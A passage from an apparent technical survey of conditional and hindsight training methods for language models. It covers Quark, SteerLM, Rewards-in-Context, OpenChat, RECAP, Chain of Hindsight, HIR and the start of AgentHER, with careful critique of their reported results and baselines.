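The number of buckets involves a similar compromise. More buckets make each one narrower, so the top one contains only the very best outputs. This lowers toxicity, but the model moves further from the original and its text gets slightly worse. Training on the best bucket alone, the extreme case, reduced toxicity to 0.115 but sharply reduced fluency and variety.

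The KL penalty mattered less than its place in the objective suggests. Without it, toxicity was 0.192 and perplexity was 13.29. The exact penalty left toxicity nearly unchanged, at 0.194, and reduced perplexity to 12.72. The single-token shortcut gave a perplexity of 13.86, worse than with no penalty, which Lu and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimate. These differences are small, given that each result comes from a single training run. A stronger penalty had a clearer effect, making the text more fluent but slightly more toxic.

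### Several grades in one label

A single score can't show whether an answer did badly because it was wrong, rude or dull. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced the token with a line of text that grades seven attributes from 0 to 9:

quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0

SteerLM gets its grades from a separate language model, trained on the ratings that volunteers gave to answers in the Open Assistant dataset. This model can also grade datasets that have no ratings. SteerLM then trains a new model to produce each answer given its prompt and its grades. When using the new model, the developer requests the grades they want, for instance 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else.

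A 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total on 80 open-ended questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scored 94.2%. Twelve human raters also preferred SteerLM to ChatGPT 3.5, though the confidence intervals overlapped. SteerLM's answers were about 60% longer, which may have raised its score because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher.

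Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. Trained on all the Open Assistant data without labels, the model reached 79.7%. Adding the volunteers' grades as labels raised this to 96.2%. Using grades from the prediction model instead added another 4.6 points, probably because one model applies the same standard to every answer, while volunteers differ in how strict they are. The comparison shows that labels help a great deal if the developer chooses to train on mixed data, but not that the bad answers were useful, since the unlabelled model had to imitate them as if they were good.

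Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, found a similar gain with a public model, Llama 2 70B. They collected new ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on a scale from 0 to 4, and used them to train a better grader. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, the model scored 7.54 when trained with labels and 6.29 when trained the same way without them. RLHF on a different public dataset gave 7.21 and used about five times the computation. When they left out one attribute at a time, removing correctness lowered the score most, to 6.92. Length is again a possible confounder, because the labelled model's answers were about twice as long as the unlabelled one's.

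Sampling new answers matters much less in SteerLM than in Quark. Dong and colleagues had their model write answers with quality set to 9, then trained it on those answers labeled with their actual grades, but this added only 0.5 points. The later study dropped the step because the gain was so small. One plausible reason for the small gain is that the training data already contained good answers written by people, while Quark had to find its good examples among GPT-2's own outputs. SteerLM also sampled only once.

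Changing the requested grades adjusts the model's output, but not very precisely. On 100 provocative prompts, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 increased the measured toxicity from 0.063 to 0.104, while ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. Requesting more verbosity had a stronger effect in the model trained with the *HelpSteer* ratings, lengthening its answers from 422 to 1,125 characters on average. Users can also misuse these controls, and Dong and colleagues propose letting most users set only some of the grades.

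*HelpSteer2* (2024) traces the imprecision to the training objective, which doesn't measure whether an answer written for certain grades would receive them. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers from the trained model and uses a grader to estimate the distribution of answers that the requested grades should produce. Bayes' rule gives this target for any label. A KL loss then moves the model towards the estimated distribution.

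SteerLM also lacks Quark's penalty for moving away from the original model, and the evidence conflicts on whether this is harmful. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that its own version of SteerLM strayed far from the original model and wrote text with very high perplexity. In the *HelpSteer* experiments, however, the labelled model's answers had lower perplexity than the unlabelled model's (2.9 against 8.2). The two implementations differ, so the missing penalty may not explain the first result.

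NVIDIA added the method to its training software. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes it alongside RLHF, with labels on the later scale from 0 to 4, and version 25.02 of NVIDIA's user guide still documented it.

### Rewards as numbers

SteerLM's grades are whole numbers from a short scale. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead write the rewards into the prompt as decimals. They rescale each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset, then write it to one decimal place after its own marker. For example, an answer might be labeled 1.2 for harmlessness and −0.4 for helpfulness. Yang and colleagues argue that such numbers make it easier to request rewards higher than those in the training data, but they did not compare their method with SteerLM.

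The rewards often conflict, so requesting the maximum of every reward may not give the best result. Users instead weight each reward by how much it matters to them, and a formula converts the weights into requested values. With $N$ rewards, the formula requests the maximum for any reward whose weight is at least $1/N$. For a smaller weight $w$, the requested value is a fraction $Nw$ of the way from the minimum to the maximum. With weights of 0.7 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness, the prompt specifies maximum harmlessness, and helpfulness 60% of the way up its range. Using the weights directly, as 70% and 30% of the way up each range, worked less well in tests.

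Training starts with labelled data from existing datasets. The model then writes new answers to prompts that request high rewards, and the developer discards those that fail to exceed a threshold on any reward. This second stage combines labels with filtering, so its gains don't show the effect of labels alone.

Yang and colleagues compared Llama-2 7B models trained in this way with two baselines: PPO, which trains a separate model for each set of weights, and Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per reward and averages their parameters. On both a dialogue and a summarization task, the labelled model achieved better combinations of rewards than either baseline, as scored by the same reward models that supplied the labels. Training it took 153 GPU hours with two rounds of new samples, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for PPO. The PPO total covers five models at about 295 hours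 each, so a developer who needs only one set of weights would save about half the GPU hours.

### The source as the label

Outputs can also be labeled by source, without judging each one. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online, some 6,000 from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. The words that mark the speakers include the source, with "GPT4 User" and "GPT4 Assistant" for GPT-4 conversations and "GPT3 User" and "GPT3 Assistant" for GPT-3.5 conversations. When the trained model is used, every prompt has the GPT-4 form.

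The method, conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning (C-RLFT), also gives each source a reward. GPT-4 conversations get 1 and GPT-3.5 conversations get a smaller value, $\alpha$. Wang, Cheng and colleagues then solve a reward problem with a KL penalty, in which the reference is the distribution of the labelled data, $\pi_c$, instead of the pretrained model. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_c(y \mid x, c)\, \exp\big(r_c(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

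and fitting a model to it amounts to conditional training in which each example's loss is multiplied by $\exp(r_c/\beta)$.

C-RLFT has the same ideal result as plain conditional training. The reward depends only on the source, so every output with a given label has the same reward, and normalizing the probabilities cancels the exponential factor. The target under the GPT-4 label is therefore the distribution of GPT-4's answers. The weights can still matter in practice, because a model that can't fit both sources well will fit the one with the larger weight better.

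The resulting model, openchat-13b, had an average win rate of 77.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 74.4% for Llama-2-chat-13b, which Meta trained from the same base model with fine-tuning and RLHF. Most of this lead came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, and openchat-13b was slightly behind on another.

Source labels take almost no effort to produce, but they are crude. A good answer from GPT-3.5 gets a worse label than a poor one from GPT-4. The labels also reflect any other difference between the sources, including style and the kinds of question people asked each model.

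### Better than expected

Labels based on a total score can mislead when some situations are easier than others. Suppose outputs for a harmless prompt score 0.95 on average and outputs for a provocative one score 0.6. An output that scores 0.9 on the harmless prompt is worse than average, and one that scores 0.8 on the provocative prompt is much better than average, yet Quark would rank the first output higher. Reinforcement learning avoids this by using the advantage, which is the result minus the expected result in that situation, or −0.05 for the first output and 0.2 for the second.

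Robotics has adopted this idea for its labels. In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025), the company Physical Intelligence describes a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Its training method, RECAP, uses a value function to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how good the action was compared with what was expected, and trains the model with this estimate as a label. To make the robot act well, the model is given the label for high-advantage actions. The value function serves the same purpose as PPO's second network, which Quark had eliminated.

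The data combine demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people who step in when it makes a mistake. The model trains offline between rounds of data collection. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that PPO often needs very many samples and can be unstable with such large models, whereas training in rounds also lets developers test each new version on the robot before continuing.

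Physical Intelligence used RECAP to teach robots to fold laundry in homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from the whole procedure, including the human corrections and additional practice, so it is unclear how much the label contributed.

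## How does Chain of Hindsight learn from a bad and a good answer in one sequence?

Reward tokens record a separate grade for each output. But people often find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, and many human feedback datasets consist of such comparisons. Chain of Hindsight (Liu et al.) puts both answers from a comparison in one training sequence. When the trained model is used, the prompt normally includes the phrase that marks a good answer but no bad answer.

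### Building a training sequence

Each example starts from a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. A script picks a template at random and inserts the answers. One template reads "A bad answer is {negative}, a good answer is {positive}". Another puts a good summary before "a worse summary", so the bad answer doesn't always come first.

The table below splits one sequence into its parts, using a question from Liu and colleagues. They give two conflicting descriptions of the loss, and the last two columns show which parts of the sequence it covers under each.

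| Part | Text | Loss in the formula | Loss in the description of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How to explain neural networks to a child? | No | No |
| Feedback label | Bad: | No | No |
| Worse answer | Neural networks are used in forecasting and image recognition. | Yes | No |
| Feedback label | Good: | No | No |
| Better answer | A neural network is like a robot brain that learns from examples. | Yes | Yes |

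The formula amounts to

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for the tokens of either answer and 0 for everything else. (Liu and colleagues print $m_i$ inside a product of probabilities, where a single label token would make the whole product zero, so they presumably mean this sum.) A few lines later, they write that they average the loss over the last model output in the sequence. The preprint and the conference version both contain the two statements, and the README of the released code doesn't settle which one is right.

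The difference affects what the model learns. Write $y^-$ for the worse answer and $y^+$ for the better one. If the worse answer comes first, the formula trains the model to raise

$$\log \pi(y^- \mid x, \text{bad}) + \log \pi(y^+ \mid x, \text{bad}, y^-, \text{good}).$$

The first term of the loss is ordinary conditional training on a bad answer. If the loss covers only the last output, this term disappears and the bad answer serves only as context. But when a template puts the good answer first, computing the loss only on the last output trains the model only on the bad answer.

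In either case, the model may copy the first answer, particularly with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, where the two answers are often similar. Randomly masking up to 5% of the earlier tokens only slightly discourages this. Even at 5%, a 20-token phrase that both answers share stays completely visible 36% of the time, and a model can usually guess a single missing word from its neighbours. Some copying is also correct, because a better answer may differ from a worse one in only one sentence. The masking probably helps more by reducing overfitting in general, which is the other purpose Liu and colleagues give for it.

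Finally, the model trains on the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text, alongside the feedback sequences so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. Liu and colleagues give the loss on this text a weight of 1.5. Unlike Quark's KL penalty, which applies to the outputs under training, this term preserves the model's predictions on unrelated text without restricting changes to its answers to the prompts.

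### What the earlier answer adds

In a comparison, "good" means better than one particular answer. If the two answers are independent samples from the base distribution, Bayes' rule gives the target for the better one:

$$p(y^+ \mid x, y^-, \text{good}) \propto p(y^+ \mid x)\; P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^- \mid x).$$

The worse answer thus sets a level of quality that the better one has to exceed. In the earlier example, the four answers A to D have base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose now that the judge always prefers the later letter and the developer drops pairs of identical answers. The table shows the ideal model's output after the good label.

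| Before the good label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, marked as bad | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B, marked as bad | 0% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| C, marked as bad | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| No earlier answer | 0% | 47% | 38% | 15% |

The last row is an average of the other three, weighted by how often each answer loses a comparison. A accounts for 79% of the losses, B for 19% and C for 2%. Most losing answers are poor, so beating one is a fairly low standard.

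The last row is also the target of single-label conditional training on the same comparisons. In the ideal case, training on pairs therefore doesn't help a user who supplies only the good label. If Chain of Hindsight does better in practice, the reason must be how a real model learns from limited data.

Putting both answers in one sequence may help because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often much of their wording. When the worse answer is already in the context, more of what the model has left to predict is the difference that the person cared about. With single labels, the two answers appear in separate training examples, so the model can compare them only indirectly, through changes to its parameters. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained on answers paired with feedback learns to identify and correct errors.

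One could also give such a model a draft, mark it as bad and request a better answer. With answer C from the table as the draft, the ideal model always gives D. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of use in an appendix, where a model improves on an earlier summary. This approach requires an existing draft and a longer prompt, whereas their standard procedure uses only a simple positive label.

### A good label with nothing before it

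That procedure creates a mismatch if every training sequence has a bad answer before the good one, because the prompt at use has no bad answer in it. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes the same steps of fine-tuning on sequences with both answers and then using a prompt that ends in the positive phrase. A model fine-tuned only on such sequences might still write a good answer, because it learned what "a good answer" means in pretraining, but nothing in its fine-tuning would have taught it to write one without a bad answer to improve on.

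The released code avoids this gap. By default, Liu and colleagues' data script uses four formats: the good answer alone, the bad answer alone, the good answer followed by the bad one, and the bad answer followed by the good one. The model therefore practises writing a good answer directly after the prompt.

When the model is used, it has to write a good answer with no earlier answer in view. How often it trains on this depends on whether the loss covers every output in the sequence or only the last, which is unresolved. Suppose that each comparison appears once in every format. With loss on all outputs, the model trains on the good answer three times, twice with no earlier answer in view. With loss on the last output only, it trains on the good answer twice, once with no earlier answer and once after the bad one. The conditions of use therefore make up two thirds of the training on good answers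 in the first case and half in the second.

The default mix also makes Chain of Hindsight more like single-label training than its name suggests. Two of its four formats are the same ones single-label conditional training uses, and a developer can turn off the paired formats with one setting. When the model is asked for a good answer, its prompt contains no earlier answers to compare, so training on pairs helps only if what the model learned from them carries over to such prompts.

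### Comparisons with RLHF and single labels

Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and on models from Meta's OPT family. They combined three sets of human comparisons: 19,578 pairs of answers from OpenAI's WebGPT project, the dialogues in HH, and pairs of model-written summaries.

In the main test, models summarized Reddit posts. Liu and colleagues hired 75 people through an outside platform to rate the results. Each rater saw two summaries of the same post, one from Chain of Hindsight and one from another model, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The raters judged accuracy (whether the post supports the summary's statements), coherence (how easily the summary reads on its own) and coverage (how much of the important information it includes). The table shows the average of the three.

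| Compared with | Other model preferred | Tie | Chain of Hindsight preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without fine-tuning | 19.9% | 22.6% | 57.5% |
| SFT with an unlikelihood penalty on bad outputs | 21.4% | 17.0% | 61.7% |
| RLHF, using PPO | 30.8% | 24.0% | 45.3% |
| Single-label conditional training | 29.6% | 28.2% | 42.3% |

Chain of Hindsight also won against SFT on the good outputs, by 44.0% to 28.2%.

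The unlikelihood penalty had worked well against repetition, where it applied only to the repeated tokens. But most words in a rejected summary are acceptable, so penalizing all of them probably harms the model a lot. This is some evidence that it is safer to use bad answers as labelled examples than to penalize them, at least when nobody has marked which words are bad.

Judges preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries to RLHF's by 49.2% to 28.9% for coverage, but only by 38.7% to 31.8% for accuracy. Longer summaries tend to cover more, so a difference in length could explain part of the coverage result.

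The more serious doubt is about how strong the RLHF model was. Liu and colleagues trained it themselves and report that they tuned both PPO and the reward model for the best results. But PPO has many settings, and a team proposing an alternative has less reason to perfect it than a team that depends on it. The table gives some cause for suspicion, because Chain of Hindsight beat RLHF and single-label training by similar margins (14.5 and 12.7 percentage points). The two were probably close in quality, though the judges never compared them directly. That would mean either that single-label training is as good as RLHF on this task or that this RLHF model was not especially good.

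The comparison with single labels is more informative about the method itself, since both models learn from good and bad outputs with a label in front. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs. The single-label model received its feedback as prefix tokens, while Chain of Hindsight uses a variety of phrases. The amount of text may also differ, since in the code's default mix the four formats together contain each answer three times, while the two single formats alone contain it once. The 12.7-point gap is large enough that the pairs may well explain some of it, but a cleaner test would hold the wording and the amount of training constant.

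### Automatic measures

Liu and colleagues also scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. Chain of Hindsight came first on every version of ROUGE, RLHF second and single-label training a close third. ROUGE is a poor guide to quality. An accurate and complete summary can score low because it uses different words from the reference, and one wrong name or a missing "not" hardly changes the score. The references also vary in quality, since they are the short summaries that Reddit users added to their own posts. The human judgements deserve more weight, and the ROUGE scores mainly confirm that the ranking doesn't depend on one group of judges.

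The automatic test for dialogue measured how accurately a model identified which of two conversations people had preferred. Chain of Hindsight again did better than SFT and RLHF. But recognizing a better conversation is a different skill from producing one, and training on both answers side by side might improve recognition more than production.

Human judges therefore rated generated dialogue as well, and Liu and colleagues report that they preferred Chain of Hindsight there too. Live conversations would have cost too much, so Liu and colleagues took existing conversations that people had rated favourably and replaced each of the original assistant's replies with one from the model under test. The human messages stayed the same, so from the second turn on they responded to replies that the new model had not written. A reply therefore gets no credit for how it would have improved the rest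 of the conversation.

### Wording and model size

Chain of Hindsight was motivated partly by the idea that language can carry more information than a score. To test this, Liu and colleagues compared written phrases with bare "good" and "bad" labels. The version with phrases won 15.1% of comparisons, the version with labels won 10.6%, and 74.3% were ties. The paper's running text instead gives 14.1% and 11.6%, which would reduce the difference from 4.5 points to 2.5.

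Even the larger figure is a small gain, and the design gives little reason to expect more. A script produces all the phrases by filling in templates according to the rating. "A worse summary" adds no information to "bad", and neither explains what is wrong with the summary. Varied wording may help a model connect the labels with what it knows from pretraining, but using templates doesn't test whether real comments from people would help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended feedback would be possible but chose templates for this study. They simplified the templates in a later code update and reported similar performance, which also suggests that the exact phrases matter little.

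Model size mattered more. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT on good outputs among small models but overtook it as the models grew, which Liu and colleagues see as a favourable trend. Small models may have too little capacity to represent both good and bad behaviour well, and larger models are also better at using an earlier answer in their context. Either explanation suggests further gains with size. The trend is a reason to test the method on current models, but it doesn't establish how well the method would work on them, because the models studied were very weak by present standards.

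### As a baseline for later methods

Most later work uses Chain of Hindsight as a baseline, and the informative tests come from groups that have their own methods. mukhal's GitHub repository *CoH-pytorch* contains an independent version of the training code but no results from it.

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) proposes PRO, a method that learns from rankings of answers. It compares PRO with SFT, RLHF, Chain of Hindsight and direct preference optimization (DPO), using the HH data and LLaMA-7B, a stronger base model than GPT-J. Over the whole test set, Chain of Hindsight scored 24.06 for BLEU, which, like ROUGE, counts overlap with a reference text. It scored 45.00 for reward, a model's estimate of how much people would like the answer. Like the other fine-tuned models, it clearly improved on plain LLaMA-7B. Its BLEU score was higher than PRO's, but its reward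 was lower, and the paper calls that reward "mediocre".

The reward also varied across the four parts of the test set, from 39.03 to 52.63. The average therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and a reward model can have quirks that a method trained on rankings learns to satisfy. The earlier concern about baselines applies here too, because Chain of Hindsight was now the baseline and its testers had less reason to perfect it. Still, high overlap and a middling reward are a plausible result for a method trained by maximum likelihood, which teaches a model to reproduce the answers in its data. Many preferred answers in a comparison dataset are only slightly better than the rejected ones.

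DPO uses the same comparisons but puts them in the loss instead of the model's context. As *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* explains, it amounts to training a classifier to predict which answer people preferred, with the reward defined by the language model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and the predicted chance that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ increases with $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$. If training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the difference in reward is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14, and the predicted chance that the better answer wins is 53%. Minimizing the loss raises this chance by making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Chain of Hindsight, like other conditional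 training, has no loss term that directly increases this relative probability.

DPO also removes much of the complexity that made RLHF unattractive, because it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. This weakens the practical case for Chain of Hindsight, whose main appeal was learning from both answers with a simple training procedure.

Other comparisons used looser versions of the method. *Beyond Imitation* (2023), which proposes a training method based on judgements of individual words and phrases, lists it as a baseline beside SFT, PPO, DPO and RRHF, which trains a model to rank answers correctly. Its version puts "A helpful answer:" or "An unhelpful answer:" before each response and applies the loss only to selected tokens. The description doesn't mention placing the two responses in one sequence, so this version may be closer to single-label training than to the original.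 Such changes matter because a method's results as a baseline depend heavily on which parts the testers keep. *CLHA* (2024), which also uses HH and LLaMA-7B, counts Chain of Hindsight among the "top-performing" alignment algorithms, a generous description given its middling reward in the PRO comparison.

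## How does relabelling the instruction make a failure usable?

Hindsight relabelling changes the request to one that the output satisfies, whereas reward tokens and Chain of Hindsight keep the original request and attach a judgement to the output. How much relabelling helps depends on what the output demonstrates under the new request.

### Flipping the quality or rewriting the task

Relabelling can mean two different operations. Given the bad answer to the clock problem, 1605 − 1440 = 165 minutes, a script can keep the question and change the instruction to ask for a wrong answer. Or it can change the question to "What is 1605 minus 1440?", which makes 165 the right answer.

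Flipping keeps the question $x$ and raises $\log \pi(y \mid \text{wrong}, x)$, which teaches the model what a mistake on this question looks like. This helps only if it also improves the model's answers when it is asked for a correct one. Rewriting replaces $x$ with a new question $x'$ and raises $\log \pi(y \mid x')$, without a label marking the answer as bad. For this to help, practice on $x'$ must carry over to $x$, which is doubtful for subtraction and clock times.

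Hindsight experience replay, the robotics technique behind both operations, rewrites the task. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), from Zhang and colleagues, instead reverses the quality specified in the instruction. Methods from 2025 and 2026 for instruction following, web agents and robots also rewrite the task, so they are closer to hindsight experience replay than HIR is.

### The HIR loop

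HIR needs questions with known answers and alternates between collecting outputs and training on them.

1. Sample. The model answers training questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A sampling temperature of 1 keeps the outputs varied.
2. Judge. A script compares the final answer with the known one.
3. Relabel. If the output fits the instruction, the script leaves the instruction alone. Otherwise it swaps "correct" for "wrong".
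4. Train. The model trains on the relabelled examples for ten epochs, and the loop starts again.

The relabelling rule works in both directions. If the model were asked for a wrong answer and gave a correct one, the rule would pair that answer with the instruction to answer correctly. This case doesn't arise in the published algorithm, because sampling always uses the same starting instruction.

Zhang and colleagues also relabel partial outputs. They pick a random position $i$ in an output, move everything before it into the model's input, judge the remainder, and train the model to produce that remainder under the resulting instruction. Their script checks only the final answer, which every remainder contains, so the label is the same wherever the cut falls. The method would give the denser feedback they claim if the judge could grade single sentences. With their script, the random cut mainly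 changes how much weight each token gets in training. If the cut is uniformly random in a 50-token output, the last token is in every remainder, while the first is in only one in fifty.

The full loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervise}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}},$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$. The supervised term is conditional training on the relabelled examples. For a batch of $n$ examples, each with an instruction $c_i$, a question $x_i$ and an output $y_i$, the contrastive term is

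$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid c_i, x_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid c_k, x_k)}.$$

HIR's contrastive loss term trains the model to make an output more probable under its own instruction and question than under the others in the batch. In a batch of two, an output with probability 0.6 under its own instruction and question and 0.3 under the other pair adds 0.41 to the loss. If the 0.3 falls to 0.1, it adds only 0.15. Plain conditional training lacks this term and relies on the labels alone to separate good behaviour from bad. However, the other examples in a batch usually differ in the question as well as the instruction, so the term rarely contrasts "correct" with "wrong" on the same problem.

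The entropy term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_{k} P_k \log P_k,$$

where $P_k$ is presumably the probability of an output. (Zhang and colleagues use the same letter for a log-probability elsewhere.) The sum is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly, so the term discourages early certainty. Certainty is a problem in a loop that learns from its own samples, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer never finds the right one.

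### Results on BigBench

Zhang and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-large (about 780 million parameters) separately on each of 12 reasoning tasks from the BigBench collection. They used 80% of each task's questions for training and the rest for testing. Ten of the tasks are multiple choice. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, for example, people swap balls and the model has to identify who holds which ball at the end. The number in brackets is the number of objects.

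| Task | Untrained | PPO | Fine-tuning on correct answers | HIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (3) | 29.3 | 35.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) | 15.6 | 15.6 | 17.0 | 61.2 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (7) | 6.6 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 42.6 |
| Logical Deduction (3) | 33.3 | 57.0 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Logical Deduction (5) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 61.0 | 67.0 |
| Logical Deduction (7) | 49.3 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
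| Date Understanding | 35.1 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| Penguins in a Table | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | 20.0 | 30.0 | 90.0 | 77.8 |
| Object Counting (open answer) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Word Sorting (open answer) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 24.7 | 3.4 |
| Mean | 26.8 | 34.7 | 64.1 | 67.7 |

HIR averages 33 points more than PPO and about 11 more than filtering. The PPO result is probably weak evidence of how well PPO can perform. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 settings on one task and used the best for all twelve tasks, and the settings they list leave only two layers of the model trainable. They list no such restriction for HIR, and they call PPO's performance unsatisfactory.

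Fine-tuning is the more interesting comparison because it trains on the correct answers, whereas HIR learns only whether each attempt was right. HIR's overall lead comes entirely from Tracking Shuffled Objects with five and seven objects, where fine-tuning scored no better than guessing. Fine-tuning scored 100% with three objects, so the baseline may have failed to train on the two larger versions. On the other ten tasks, fine-tuning averages 73.9 and HIR 70.8, which is a good result for HIR given how much less information it learns from.

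The results also look noisy. With FLAN-T5-base, a model about a third the size, HIR scored 68.3% on seven objects and 36.8% on five, although seven should be harder. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on seven objects but better on five. Averaged over all tasks, HIR improved the smaller model by 43 points and the larger by 41, so the average gain is much more reliable than the score on any one task.

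Multiple choice also suits a method that learns from wrong answers. If the model has tried two wrong answers to a question with three options, only the right one is left. A wrong answer to an open question rules out almost nothing, which may be why HIR fell behind fine-tuning on both open-answer tasks.

The ablations cover three tasks.

| Version | Geometric Shapes | Tracking Shuffled Objects (3) | Logical Deduction (3) |
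|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIR | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Without partial outputs | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Without the entropy term | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
| Without label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |

Label smoothing, a standard technique, trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in each token. Like the entropy term, it stops the model from settling on one answer too soon. Without label smoothing, the model does worse on Logical Deduction than with no training. The size of the entropy term's effect is puzzling. Geometric Shapes offers ten options, so with a weight of 0.001 the term can change the loss for one choice by at most 0.0023. Either the implementation sums the term over much more than one choice, or part of the drop from 90.3 to 47.2 is variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues didn't report a version without the contrastive term, the part that most clearly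 separates HIR from simpler methods.

### Is "Generate a wrong answer" more than a bad token?

In the ideal case, relabelling the instruction is equivalent to labelling each output with a reward token. Sampling always uses the same starting instruction, so the two instructions assigned afterwards separate the outputs only by correctness. If a developer replaced them with two new reward tokens, only the labels would change, and Bayes' rule would give the same targets. The correctness verdict also provides at most one bit of information per output, and about 0.47 bits on average if the model solves a tenth of the problems.

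The wording could still matter in practice, because a new token has no meaning to begin with, while FLAN-T5 has already learned to follow instructions and what "correct" and "wrong" mean. This advantage should be largest in the first round and shrink as training gives the new token a meaning. The two instructions also differ by only one word, so the model has to give that word a lot of weight.

A bigger difference from Quark is how HIR divides the outputs. Quark with two buckets would split them at the median, so if 10 of 100 answers were right, its top bucket would hold those 10 and 40 wrong ones. HIR would give its "correct" instruction only to the 10. However, this difference comes from how the outputs are judged and sorted, and a reward token could mark correctness just as well.

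Zhang and colleagues mention, but didn't try, going further by putting an answer's percentile rank in the new instruction. If a reward model placed an answer at the 75th percentile, the new instruction could be to write an answer that ranks about there. This is Quark's bucket token written out in words, but a model might also be able to follow instructions with percentiles it had never seen in training.

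Running HIR's loop twice, once with the two instructions and once with two meaningless tokens, would settle whether the instructions' meaning matters. The nearest evidence comes from Chain of Hindsight, where Liu and colleagues found that phrases did only slightly better than bare labels. Until someone runs the HIR experiment, it seems best to treat the instruction as a two-valued reward token written in plain English, to which HIR adds a contrastive loss.

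### Dropping the requirements an answer missed

A request with several requirements is simple to rewrite. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, delete the requirements that an answer failed and keep the ones it met. If a user asks for a two-paragraph critique in all capitals with a label on each paragraph, and the model leaves out the labels, the new request is for a two-paragraph critique in all capitals.

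Hindsight instruction Replay is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes six answers to each request. Code checks requirements such as length and format, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, checks others, such as style. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. When the list of requirements is long, nearly every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing. Rewarding the fraction of requirements met gives the model more to learn from, but two answers can then get the same reward for quite different failures.

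The replay method picks two of the failed answers, removes the requirement each one missed from its request, and gives the answer a reward of 1 under the shortened request. The original examples stay in the training data with a reward of 0. Since the two requests differ only in the missed requirement, the pair of examples identifies why the answer failed, which a yes/no flip does not.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three small models on 16,000 requests and tested them on seven instruction-following benchmarks. Compared with reinforcement learning that rewards the fraction of requirements met, replay raised the average score by 3.6 points for both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and by 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B. On IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.6% without further training, 77.3% with the fractional reward and 81.0% with replay. Scores on mathematics, science and general knowledge changed by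 at most three points. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged responses in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement in style may be specific to that judge.

### Writing a new request for a failed web task

Most failed attempts don't come with a checklist. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) deals with attempts by agents, which are language models that act in several steps by opening web pages or calling online services. A trajectory is the record of such an attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and what it saw after each one. AgentHER turns failed trajectories into training data in four stages.

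1. Classify the failure. A detector assigns one of six types, such as an incomplete task, a violated constraint or a tool error. It discards runs that produced nothing useful and runs with serious faults, such as invented observations. The rest get a weight between 0.3 and 1.
2. Summarize what the agent achieved. The summary may contain only facts that appear in the trajectory.
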